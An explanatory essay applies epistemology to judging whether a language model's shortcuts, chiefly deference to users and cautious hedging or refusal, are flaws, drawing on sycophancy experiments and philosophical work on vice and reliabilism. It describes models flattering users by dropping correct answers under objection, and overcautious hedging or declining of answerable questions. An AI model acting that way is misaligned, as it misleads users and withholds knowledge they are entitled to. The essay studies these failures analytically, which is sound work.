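# How to judge whether a model's reasoning shortcut is an epistemic flaw

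## What is being judged: heuristics, mistakes and flaws

The large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude often take shortcuts, such as agreeing with a user who objects or declining a question when they are unsure. These shortcuts save effort and often give good answers, but they also fail in ways that mislead people. Deciding whether a shortcut is a defect in the model or a reasonable habit that sometimes goes wrong takes both engineering and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

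Suppose a user asks a model which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day, and the model correctly answers Jupiter. The user replies, "I think that's wrong," without giving a reason or naming another planet. The model apologises and changes its answer to Saturn, which turns a little more slowly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) test models with many such challenges in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* In some, the user only doubts a correct answer, and in others the user asks "Are you sure?" and then names a wrong one.

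The final answer is false, so the model has made a mistake. The mistake may come from a flaw, such as a tendency to drop correct answers whenever anyone questions them. Or the model's habit of giving way may be a good one that failed in this case. If most people who object to this model's answers are right, giving way is sound practice, even though it led to a wrong answer on the Jupiter question. The transcript would look the same either way, so judging the habit requires evidence from outside the transcript.

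### Errors, habits and limits

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for reaching an answer from a few cues instead of weighing all the evidence. In the Jupiter exchange, the cue is the user's disagreement, and the neglected evidence is whatever the model learned in training about how fast planets rotate. In *Heuristic decision making*, a review of research on such rules, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) dispute the classical view in psychology that heuristics cause more errors than full calculation, because the assumptions behind full calculation often fail in practice. How well a heuristic works in an uncertain world therefore has to be tested, and calling a rule a heuristic doesn't imply that it is faulty. It also doesn't imply that the rule is stored as text inside the model. "It gives way when users object" describes a pattern in the model's behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it.

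The wording of a rule also shows little about whether the rule is good. The journalist Louis Heren advised that when a politician tells you something in confidence, you should first ask yourself why he is lying to you. In *Vice Epistemology*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2016) argues that if long experience of politicians justified Heren's suspicion, his advice was "an empirically grounded heuristic". Someone who follows the same advice merely because they dislike politicians has a prejudice.

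An epistemic flaw is a persistent defect in how a system gains, keeps or shares knowledge. A model that ignores a sound correction fails to gain knowledge. The model that swapped Jupiter for Saturn failed to keep knowledge, and also failed to share it, because it gave the user the wrong planet. An epistemic vice is an epistemic flaw for which the system can also be criticised. *Vice Ontology* (Cassam, 2017) uses the term similarly, defining a vice as a "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible" trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically obstructs knowledge. A model can have an epistemic flaw whether or not it makes sense to criticise a model.

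A flaw is a standing disposition, something the model tends to do over many questions and many runs, whereas an error is one wrong output. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a model that gives in to an objection once may hold firm against it on the next run. Finding a disposition therefore takes counting. Shapira and colleagues set a user's assertion against the model's own answer and recorded how often the model switched to the user's position. Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5, from the same developer, 78%. You could not detect this difference by seeing each model switch once.

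Those two percentages measure how readily each model changes its answer. On half of the questions, the model started out wrong and the user offered the right answer, so the percentages include good changes as well as bad ones and don't yet measure fault.

A limit of ability is a separate case. Suppose the model had said Saturn from the start because it hadn't reliably learned the fact in training. The error would then come from missing knowledge, which more or better training data might supply, rather than from how the model responds to users. To exclude such errors from their tests of false claims, Shapira and colleagues first asked each question without anyone's opinion attached and kept only the questions the model answered correctly. This filter does not remove every limit. A model may yield to all objections because it cannot tell an informed objection from an idle one, and then the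 habit is hard to separate from the limit.

### Deference and caution

The rest of this report uses two heuristics as its main examples. The first is deference, which means changing or choosing an answer because someone else asserts it. Nobody could learn much without it. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who changes her mind when a doctor presents a diagnosis. The doctor's word is evidence, and she would be foolish to ignore it. A model is in the same position whenever its information is out of date and a user or document supplies the newer fact.

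The bad form of deference is sycophancy, which is deferring to a user more than the user's assertion is worth as evidence. Botas and colleagues measure something very close to this, which they call "epistemic deference". A model shows it when its expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance over and above any new evidence the user has supplied. Their term covers only this excess, while deference in the wider sense also includes reasonable trust, such as a patient's trust in her doctor.

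Sycophancy can shift an answer without reversing it. Botas and colleagues imagine an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will collapse, and whose boss is convinced that it will close. The employee says that things might not work out but that there is still hope. He has moved part of the way towards the boss's view without endorsing it, and only because the boss holds it. A test that records only reversals would not detect this shift.

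Other tests make the opposite error and count too much as a flaw. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Kim and colleagues treat a model's first response as its assessment of the question and any later change of stance as the result of sycophancy. This makes scoring easy, but it assumes that every change is sycophantic, which is the point in dispute. A model that was unsure at first may have good reason to change its answer when someone disagrees, yet it gets the same score as a model that abandons a fact it had every reason to keep.

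The second example is caution, which means withholding, hedging or refusing an answer to avoid error or harm. Its simplest form is abstention, such as saying "I don't know". Here too the good form is easy to recognise. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that someone who looks into a question, finds the evidence inconclusive and suspends judgement has exercised a competence in recognising that she is not in a position to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes his view alongside the more familiar idea that people show competence by getting things right. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes both good forms as ideals for AI systems: honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and a disposition to revise beliefs rather than cling to them dogmatically.

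Caution is an error when the model could have answered well and there was no harm to avoid. If the model in the example had replied that it could not be sure which planet has the shortest day, it would have left the user without a fact it could supply. Such errors are easy to overlook because the transcript contains no false statement.

A single reply can also use both heuristics. If the model answers the user's objection with "You may be right, I'm not certain", it both yields to the user and hedges. Whether that is a proper response to disagreement depends on how good the model's reasons for answering Jupiter were and how much weight the user's doubt deserved.

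### Knowledge, and what a model "believes"

These definitions all depend on the concept of knowledge. To know something is to hold a true belief, with enough confidence, on a good basis. The first condition rules out someone who believes the answer is Saturn. The second rules out someone who has read that it is Jupiter but is too unsure to rely on it. The third rules out a lucky guess, and reflects a view shared by many philosophers in this field that knowledge is true belief that is not true by accident.

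Heren's advice shows why the basis of a belief matters. Suppose a politician really is lying, and a listener thinks so only because he dislikes politicians. His belief is true, and he may be very confident of it, but Cassam argues that he does not know the politician is lying, because his dislike does not justify the belief. Likewise, a model that answered Jupiter only because the user seemed to favour it would have the right answer on a poor basis.

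Language models may not believe anything, so a model's belief here means only the answer it gives and the probability it assigns to that answer, with no claim about an inner life. Chalmers similarly uses the term "quasi-beliefs" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* to discuss what a model takes to be the case without first settling whether it has a mind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a pragmatic test, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict its behaviour.

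That test can fail, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried it on a range of models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used three kinds of problem: whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each of 500 cases of each kind, they asked the model for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of these outputs and used it to predict the rest.

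For highly capable models, predictions based on a single number, the inferred belief, put held-out responses in the correct order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, so the word "belief" suits those models less well. The probabilities that models state in words were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief, especially in the strongest models. All of the problems had two possible answers, so the results may not carry over to more open-ended questions.

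The confidence a model reports when asked for a number may differ from the confidence its ordinary prose conveys. Botas and colleagues therefore use only the prose. They have other models read each response and judge what someone who wrote it would consider a fair bet on the claim. This seems the better measure when the worry is what users come away believing, since most users read a paragraph and never ask for a probability.

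A harder objection is that the model in the example might still have believed Jupiter and said Saturn only to be agreeable. On the behavioural reading, this becomes a question about what the model would answer if there were nobody to please. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would see it and would score it for factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both. This doesn't reveal what goes on inside the model, but it counts against the idea that the model privately keeps its answer and conceals it. It also fits a warning in the paper on deception detectors that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs. Since the model in the example answered Jupiter without the user's objection and Saturn with it, what it believes is best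 stated relative to a conversation.

### Two criteria, and what depends on the verdict

There are two rival criteria for deciding whether a heuristic is at fault. Under the obstruction criterion, a heuristic is a flaw if it systematically gets in the way of knowledge in its setting, meaning the population of questions, users and sources across which the model uses it. Under the outcome criterion, each use of a heuristic is judged by whether it gave the right answer.

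The model's deference in the Jupiter exchange fails the outcome criterion because Saturn is false. We can't tell whether it fails the obstruction criterion until we know how well deference works across the setting. The two criteria can also disagree. If the model had started with Saturn and a user who was only guessing had talked it into Jupiter, that use of deference would pass the outcome criterion. The habit would still fail the obstruction criterion if the model followed guessers everywhere and most of them were wrong.

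Developers need the verdict to decide how to respond. A flaw that shows up wherever people use the model may call for retraining. If the trouble is confined to one product, new instructions may be enough, and a sound habit that occasionally fails through bad luck is best left alone. Each of these choices has drawbacks, as the remedies that Shapira and colleagues tried show. They wrote instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. In two small models with public weights, they also used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. Both remedies made models defer less to users, but also made them less willing to accept the same claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools. The correlation between the two declines was 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the small ones.

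A more targeted intervention had the same side effect. In each of the small models, the researchers chose 1,000 weights out of billions, using only examples of sycophancy, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general performance held up. But when a model's first answer was wrong and a reliable source pointed to the right one, the altered models corrected themselves less often than before.

When the assertion came instead from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 is much harder than Sonnet 5 to talk out of a correct answer, but it is also much harder to correct when it is wrong. Someone who looked only at how often each model gives in to users would call Opus 5 the sounder one and might train other models to resemble it, which would make them more likely to reject corrections they should accept.

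Shapira and colleagues offer no rule for how far a model should revise its answers. They take it as clear that a model should reject a plainly false claim and accept a reliable correction. Most real conversations fall between those two cases, and they think the weight a model should then give a user's word depends on the stakes and on the role people want the model to play.

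## Describing the heuristic, its setting and the alternative

Before judging a heuristic, you have to decide what it is, where the model uses it and what the model could have done instead. People who disagree about whether a model is at fault have often made these decisions differently without noticing.

### One act, several rules

Suppose a public library's chatbot answers yes-or-no questions about opening times. It tells a user that her local branch is closed on Monday. She replies, correctly, that she works there and it is open, and the chatbot changes its answer.

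The chatbot may have been following the rule "agree with the user", or the rule "adopt any claim in the prompt", which covers documents as well as users. Or it may adopt claims in proportion to the source's stated reliability, which on a yes-or-no question means accepting claims from sources that seem reliable and ignoring the others. All three rules predict what the chatbot did here, but they predict different behavior in other cases.

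The table compares this exchange (case 1) with five more invented ones. In every case a claim contradicts the chatbot's first answer, so a rule gives the right answer if it makes the chatbot adopt a true claim or ignore a false one. The rule "agree with the user" doesn't apply to documents, so under it the chatbot keeps its first answer in cases 4 and 5.

| Case | Source of the claim | Seems reliable? | Claim | Agree with the user | Adopt any claim | Weigh the source |
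|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User who works at the branch | Yes | True | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | User who says he is guessing | No | False | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | User passing on a rumour | No | False | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | This week's notice from the branch | Yes | True | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5 | The council's holiday calendar | Yes | True | Wrong | Right | Right |
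| 6 | User who works at the branch | Yes | False | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | | | | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The habit that produced the chatbot's good answer in case 1 fails in the other five cases if the habit is agreeing with users, but fails only once if it is weighing sources.

A cautious answer can also have several causes. A model may decline to give a drug dose because it is unsure, because it declines all medical questions, or because the developer's instructions made it more careful. Declining when unsure could be a sound habit even if declining every medical question is a bad one.

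### The generality problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. It arises for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and these events belong to endlessly many types. They are a case of vision, which is fairly reliable, and of judging a tree by its leaf shape. They are also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although Smith can see through this one because it is a window.

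Conee and Feldman set conditions that any solution must meet. It must be principled, so it can't pick a convenient type for each case. They compare that practice to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, and deciding only after each race what made the winner suitable. A solution must also give believable verdicts, and it must describe the process without building the verdict into the description. A type like "belief based on adequate evidence" fails this last condition.

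The last condition rules out "the model is sycophantic" as the description of a heuristic at this stage, because sycophancy means deferring to a user more than is warranted, which is already a judgment. The description has to be something like "changes its answer when a user objects twice", which a person could check without knowing whether the change was wise.

Everyday descriptions tend to be too broad. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but useless for telling how many leaves it has, yet both are cases of "brief and hasty scanning". Very narrow descriptions fail too. Suppose Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have that pattern of notches, the type "seeing exactly this pattern and concluding that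 it is an elm" is perfectly reliable, and Jones's numerology is judged as good as a botanist's judgement. Conee and Feldman think the prospects for solving this problem are "worse than bleak".

Lyons disagrees with this pessimism in *Algorithm and Parameters*, and his proposal is more useful here. He would classify a process by its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and its parameters, the general variables that systematically affect how the procedure runs. Looking up 7 × 8 in a table and adding up eight 7s give the same answer by different algorithms. Lighting and attention are parameters of vision, but the day of the week isn't, because no psychological law involves it. Lyons applies this to an uncle who picks up a belief about immigrants from Fox News. The channel's name isn't part of the process, but the uncle's affinity for the channel is a parameter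 if it makes him more willing to accept what he hears.

Lyons limits how finely algorithms can be divided by asking what would happen if part of the machinery were missing. If you couldn't destroy the ability to recognise dogs without also destroying the ability to recognise cats, the two abilities share an algorithm. He relies on human psychology to decide where one algorithm ends and another begins, and nobody has an equally settled science of language models. But researchers can remove parts of a model, which they can't do to a person. When Shapira and colleagues set to zero the weights they had linked to sycophancy, their two small models also became worse at accepting correct answers from reliable sources. By Lyons's test, that is some reason to think one process produces both behaviours, and so to describe those models as following "adopt any claim" rather than "agree with the user".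 A different choice of weights might still separate the two behaviours, so the result isn't proof.

Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that the problem is specific to process reliabilism. The obstruction criterion faces the problem whoever is right, because applying it means determining what a heuristic does systematically, and that depends on which uses count as uses of the same heuristic. The outcome criterion avoids the problem because it applies to one answer at a time, but for the same reason a developer can't use it to learn about the heuristic that produced the answer.

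### Two tests for a description

A description can be useful without being the only correct one, but it has to pass two tests. Whoever chooses it should settle on it before seeing how well the rule scores, so that the score doesn't influence the choice.

One way to test a description is to use it to predict what the model will do in cases that weren't used to form it. The most informative cases are those where the candidate rules predict different behavior. In the library example, a user who admits to guessing separates "weigh the source" from the other two rules, and a notice from the branch separates "agree with the user" from the other two. Together, these cases could distinguish all three rules, given enough repeated runs to allow for randomness. This is why experiments on deference keep a claim the same and vary who makes it.

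The other test is to reword the message. If the chatbot gives way to "I work there and it's open" but not to "It's open, I work there", none of the three rules describes it. Wording often has this kind of effect. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found behaviour consistent with human cognitive biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances, and the rate varied with how detailed the prompt was. A tester who used only one prompt would have missed this variation.

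A description that fails this test can sometimes be repaired. If the model reliably defers to users who sound certain but not to hesitant ones, the user's tone is a parameter in Lyons's sense and belongs in the description. If rewording changes the answers without a discernible pattern, the model may have no heuristic in that area, only unstable answers.

Rewording also guards against underrating a model. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that incidental features of a task can make a model fail at something it is competent to do. If a chatbot ignores the branch's notice because of its awkward format, it has trouble with formats, and it would be wrong to describe it as distrusting documents. Rathkopf and Millière recommend supplementing behavioural experiments with evidence about mechanisms.

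### Where the model uses it, and whose knowledge counts

After identifying the heuristic, an evaluator still has to choose the environment in which to measure it. Lyons treats this as a separate problem and lists some of the answers reliabilists have given, including the environment where the process is in use, the one it was designed for, and a "normal" world. The choice can reverse the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a well-known thought experiment in which Henry drives through a county whose residents have secretly replaced nearly every barn with a fake. He happens to stop by the only real one and correctly says that it is a barn. His ability to recognize barns is excellent across the country but almost worthless in that county, and philosophers still disagree about whether he knows he is looking at a barn. Sosa defines a competence by how it performs "in appropriately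 normal conditions", which leaves open which conditions are normal.

The sensible default is to judge a deployed model's heuristic on the questions, users and sources the model actually encounters, since those users are the people it will inform or mislead. A habit of deferring to users might work very well in a tool that only library staff can open and poorly on the library's public website. The two settings should be judged separately, because an average over both would not describe either one accurately.

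The setting must not be too narrow, though. If it contains only the question about Monday, every rule is right either always or never, and the obstruction criterion becomes the same as the outcome criterion. Lyons reports that a rival solution to the generality problem had this flaw because it classified processes by every factor that changes the probability of a true belief. Whether the belief is true is one such factor, so the theory implied that a belief is justified if and only if it is true.

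It also matters whose knowledge the heuristic is supposed to serve. According to the encyclopedia entry, Jason Kawall distinguishes intellectual virtues that help their owner know things, such as sharp perception, from those that help other people know things, such as honesty and a willingness to explain one's reasons. A model can do well on one count and badly on the other. Suppose the library chatbot assigns a 97% probability to the branch being open but tells the user that it can't be sure. Its estimate is fine, but the user has learned almost nothing.

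When a person reads the answers, that person's knowledge should count most. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models complete patterns in text and don't form beliefs about the world, while the models' fluent answers give users a feeling of knowing without having to exercise judgement. If so, only the user's knowledge should count. That seems too strong when a model works through a long task on its own and relies on its earlier answers to choose its next step, because what the model takes to be true then affects everything that follows, even if nobody reads it.

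### Compared with what?

A heuristic can look bad beside one alternative and good beside another. In the library example, a chatbot with no deference would always keep its first answer and be right in three of the six cases (2, 3 and 6). Agreeing with the user scores one, so it is worse than having no heuristic. Adopting any claim also scores three, so it is no improvement, while weighing the source scores five.

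An ideal reasoner with the same information would also score five, because nothing in case 6 showed that the employee had misremembered. To get that case right, the chatbot would need more information, which it could get by looking up the week's timetable before every answer. That takes time and computing power, so it isn't fair to fault a rule that uses almost none of either for skipping the lookup. The fairest comparison is usually with the best available rule that uses the same resources. Comparing the heuristic with no heuristic is still useful, because the developer should remove it if it does worse, and comparing it with the ideal reasoner shows how much there is to gain from using more time and computing power.

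The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues made the best-known case for judging simple rules in this way. They call a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment where people use it, whether or not it obeys the textbook rules of logic and probability. Simple rules take less effort to use, and they can also be more accurate. The expected squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared, plus its variance, plus noise that no method can remove. Bias is how far the estimates are off on average, and variance is how much they would change if the reasoner had learned from a different sample of experience. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 9. Leaving the noise aside, the simple rule's expected error is 4 + 1 = 5, and the flexible method's is 9. The flexible method does worse because it has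 learned chance features of its sample along with the real pattern.

Research on estimation shows that how well a rule works depends heavily on where it is used. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses an example in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. People who have to guess when George Washington was first elected president may start from 1776, the year they associate with the revolution, and adjust upwards. Their typical estimate is around 1786.5, and the right answer is 1789. They adjust too little, which is a bias, but they get within three years of the truth with very little effort. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people spun a wheel before estimating how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, and their estimates leaned towards the number on the wheel. Both groups' answers stayed near a starting number, but only the Washington group's number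 was evidence about the answer.

Bishop and J. D. Trout have built a general theory of good reasoning, strategic reliabilism, on similar ideas. On their view, someone reasons well by using limited effort efficiently, on problems that matter, with strategies that are reliable across a wide range of problems. The theory therefore considers the importance of the problem as well as accuracy and effort. A chatbot might reasonably skip the timetable check for a question about library hours and still be at fault for skipping a similar check when a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together.

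Critics complain that standards of this kind depend too much on context, and Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* responds to that objection. A more practical worry is that, for any error, a clever enough defender can find an environment in which it makes sense. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West accused the defenders of being Panglossian, after Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believed that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Kahneman complained that they excused the errors of subjects but not those of psychologists.

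### The dispute applied to language models

Thorstad applies this argument to language models in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. He counts something as a cognitive bias in a model if it would be a bias in a human doing the same task, and he argues that several reported biases don't qualify.

In one case, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort texts about drug interactions into five categories. One of these, "no interaction", makes up 85.2% of the data. The researchers then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model, knowing nothing about the drugs, would choose each category 20% of the time. With the largest training set, the model chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, 52 percentage points above that baseline.

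Thorstad replies that 20% is the wrong comparison. A model that has learned most pairs of drugs don't interact should use that fact when it has no other information, and 72% is, if anything, too low. He adds that the 20% depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Merging the four positive categories into one would raise the supposedly unbiased figure to 50% without changing anything about the drugs.

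This seems right about the standard, but Lin and Ng's results don't fit his account as well as he suggests. He describes the tendency as growing with the amount of training data, but the model chose "no interaction" about 46% of the time after 10 examples, 98% after 100 and 60% after 1,000. The 98% figure is well above the 85.2% in the data, so reasonable reliance on past experience doesn't obviously explain it, and the model may not do well even by the better standard.

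Thorstad also disputes the reported anchoring bias in code generation. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) found that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, shifted its output towards misleading solutions placed in the prompt. These solutions began with the opening lines of a correct solution and continued with tempting but wrong lines, such as code that prints a value when it should return it. Codex's accuracy fell, and the wrong lines often appeared in its own code.

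Thorstad thinks that copying the misleading code is a bias only if the model gave that code more weight than it deserved as evidence. The code was relevant, since it began with part of the right answer, and a model trained mostly on helpful prompts has good reason to expect helpful ones. This argument depends on the setting and could fail in another. Someone who asks a model to find the bug in their program supplies wrong code in good faith, and a model that copies the bug doesn't help them. Thorstad also doesn't weigh the task description and examples of correct results that each prompt included. If the copied lines contradicted those examples, the model had grounds for rejecting them, and that could show the over-reliance that he says nobody has proved.

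He also borrows an argument from Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues. When systems as different as people and language models show the same apparent bias, the bias is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem, since it would be surprising for both to make the same mistake independently. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they aren't independent, and a shared bias could instead be an error the model learned from us. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a related point, that similar outputs can come from quite different processes.

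In a summary of an earlier version of *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) accepts that models show real and undesirable framing effects. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic test of framing, a disease is expected to kill 600 people and there are two programmes for fighting it. Some people read how many each programme would save and others read how many would die, and the wording changes which programme they prefer. Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller found the same pattern in language models. The strategy that worked for drug interactions isn't available here, because it would require finding information that is in one wording but not the other, and both wordings describe the same programmes with the same results.

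## Judging by systematic obstruction of knowledge

Cassam developed the obstruction criterion to explain human failings such as arrogance and gullibility. He calls the theory obstructivism and sets it out in *The Anatomy of Vice*, the first chapter of his book *Vices of the Mind* (2019). He defines a vice as a way of thinking, an attitude or a character trait that deserves criticism and "systematically obstructs the gaining, keeping or sharing of knowledge". We can use this definition as a test for an epistemic flaw if we drop the condition that the vice deserves criticism.

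A heuristic fits the definition as a way of thinking. Cassam's example is wishful thinking, which he describes as something people do, perhaps only occasionally, rather than part of what they are like. He is willing to accept other kinds of failing that meet the definition, and he suggests that these may include cognitive biases, which he traces to generally useful rules of thumb.

### How a habit gets in the way

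Cassam's main example of a failure to gain knowledge comes from the Iraq War. According to Thomas Ricks's history, which Cassam relies on, senior officers including General Eric Shinseki argued that pacifying Iraq would take at least 300,000 American troops. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, insisted on fewer than 40,000. If Shinseki knew how many troops were needed, Rumsfeld could have learned this from him, but didn't because he wouldn't listen.

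Cassam illustrates the failure to keep knowledge with an imagined intelligence analyst who believes, correctly and on good grounds, that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction. A patently untrustworthy source tells him that it does. He gullibly believes the source and so loses his knowledge. A model does much the same when it drops a correct answer because a user who admits to guessing disagrees.

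Knowledge may fail to spread because an audience is too prejudiced to believe an expert or because the expert's arrogance puts them off. Cassam also counts long-windedness and obscurity as minor vices, because people can't follow such a speaker or don't have time to work out what he means. A model that gives five paragraphs of background before stating a library's closing time has this fault even if every sentence is true.

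Knowledge requires a true belief, enough confidence and a good basis, and a habit can obstruct it by undermining any of these. Arrogance and closed-mindedness make a person's beliefs less likely to be true. A model's habit of adopting whatever the latest document in its prompt claims has the same effect on the model's beliefs if many of the documents are out of date.

Other habits obstruct knowledge by taking away the belief itself. Cassam's example is underconfidence, which leads people to abandon beliefs far too easily, even true ones they hold on good grounds. He thinks it has at least as good a claim to be a vice as overconfidence. In his view, people who know something needn't be certain of it, but they must be confident enough to rely on it when deciding what to do. A model falls short of that standard if it works out that a branch is open on Monday and then plans the user's week as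 if it might be closed. Underconfidence can therefore appear as deference, when a model gives up a good answer under slight pressure, or as caution, when it never commits to the answer.

A habit can also leave a belief true but make confidence in it unjustified. Cassam thinks justified confidence needs both a reliable method and a rational basis. Suppose a user correctly guesses the library's hours, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone tells her she is right. She now takes her guess for a confirmed fact, although the chatbot would have confirmed a wrong guess just as readily. A chatbot that checked the timetable would have given her knowledge, but a test that counted only wrong answers would not distinguish the two chatbots, because both answered correctly.

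### What "systematically" allows

A habit can obstruct knowledge systematically without doing so every time. Cassam needs to allow exceptions because closed-mindedness sometimes protects people who are right from others who know less. In *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?*, Madison reports a similar point from J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, that dogmatism helps people who start with true beliefs keep them, and that gullibility works well among people who always tell the truth.

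Cassam replies that a trait should be judged by its normal effect, which seems right. He also doubts that closed-mindedness is what helps people know things in the examples, since the virtue of tenacity may be responsible instead. And if closed-mindedness does make someone hold on to a belief, his confidence isn't justified, so he hasn't protected any knowledge. This second reply comes close to making closed-mindedness harmful by definition. An evaluator can't argue that way about a model, for the reason Conee and Feldman gave when they ruled out descriptions with the verdict built in. The evaluator has to leave open the possibility that a habit like "keeps its first answer when a user objects" helps.

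The word "systematically" comes from the philosopher Julia Driver, who holds that a moral virtue is a trait that "produces more good (in the actual world) than not systematically". Her wording allows for luck, since someone whose kindness happens to turn out badly still has a virtue if kindness generally does good. It also makes the verdict depend on the world we live in. According to *Against obstructivism* (Dolin, 2025), Driver accepts that kindness would be a vice in a world where it did mostly harm on a large scale.

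Cassam also restricts the test to a trait's effects in the actual world and worlds similar to it. For a deployed model, the actual world corresponds to its current setting, and similar worlds correspond to settings it could easily find itself in, such as the same website with next month's users. If a habit of deferring to users scores well only because library staff happened to ask most of the questions in March, the score doesn't show that the habit serves the public.

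### False beliefs or lost knowledge

Driver and Cassam both judge traits by their effects. In Dolin's summary, Driver thinks an intellectual vice systematically produces mostly false beliefs, while Cassam thinks it obstructs knowledge. They disagree about a dogmatist whose beliefs are mostly true. On Driver's account, his dogmatism isn't a vice. Cassam thinks it is, because a belief held dogmatically is unjustified and so isn't knowledge even when it is true.

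Whether dogmatism obstructs knowledge depends on why the belief persists. Suppose a man learned chemistry from a good textbook and would never reconsider any of it. It would be odd to deny that he knows water contains hydrogen, since he believes it on good evidence and his dogmatism hasn't yet made him ignore any. It makes more sense to say that his dogmatism obstructs knowledge if he has since ignored strong evidence against something he believes. An evaluator can test a model for this difference by giving it weak and then strong evidence against its answer. If the model is equally unmoved by both, its firmness doesn't come from weighing the evidence.

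Driver's measure is a poor way to judge whether a model is too cautious. A model that declined every question would create no false beliefs, so it would have no fault on her account, even though its users would learn nothing. A measure can identify excessive caution only if it counts the knowledge users don't get as a loss, as Cassam's does.

### Faults that seem to obstruct nothing

In his thesis *Bad Judgement*, Dolin finds difficulties in accounts of vice based on motives and in those based on effects. He argues that a trait can be a vice without obstructing knowledge, and takes one example from Crerar (2018). Some people have an endless appetite for celebrity gossip or sports trivia. They gain a great deal of knowledge, because trivia is easy to learn and they may use excellent sources. We can still criticise them if they neglect more important matters, such as their health.

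Dolin's suggested repair is to say that vices obstruct valuable knowledge, and an evaluator should accept it. If a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together and a model replies with an accurate history of both but leaves out the interaction, the patient gains many true beliefs but not the one she needed. Counting facts would make that reply look good, so the evaluator has to give more weight to facts that matter to the user.

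The repair doesn't help with Dolin's other cases, in which the person can't gain any knowledge. Someone who can only wait for medical results may do so calmly or in a rage. The rage doesn't delay the results, but Dolin thinks the impatience deserves criticism. He thinks people also deserve criticism if they stop caring about questions they can never answer, such as questions about their family that only dead relatives could have answered.

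An obstructivist can seemingly explain why impatience is a vice. Dolin grants that it can get in the way of knowledge on other occasions, and a trait that does so systematically is still a vice when it obstructs nothing. Indifference to the unanswerable is harder to explain, because a trait described that way can never obstruct knowledge. An obstructivist could describe it more broadly, as indifference to whatever looks hard to find out, which would obstruct knowledge whenever people misjudged what they could discover. But Conee and Feldman objected to this sort of move, where a description is chosen because it makes the theory work. Dolin probably has a point about people. It matters less for a model's heuristics, since a developer has no epistemic reason to change a habit that doesn't obstruct anyone's knowledge.

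### Good intentions and bad results

Dolin also argues that a trait can obstruct knowledge without being a vice. He imagines people who grew up under domineering know-it-alls and are determined not to become like them. Any feeling of confidence reminds them of their parents or bosses, so they suppress it. They abandon old beliefs too easily and are slow to form new ones. He also imagines people who were taught to believe obediently and started thinking for themselves before they had learned to weigh evidence. Both groups systematically miss knowledge, but Dolin thinks they need gentle guidance and that criticism would be out of place.

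A model can acquire a fault in a similar way. If a developer trains a model to admit uncertainty because it states falsehoods too confidently, the model might end up hedging even about the number of days in a week.

These examples don't count against the obstruction criterion as a test for flaws. Dolin describes his overcorrectors as losing knowledge. He denies that anyone should criticise them, but that bears only on whether their flaw is also a vice. The developer should still repair the hedging model, even if its training was well intended.

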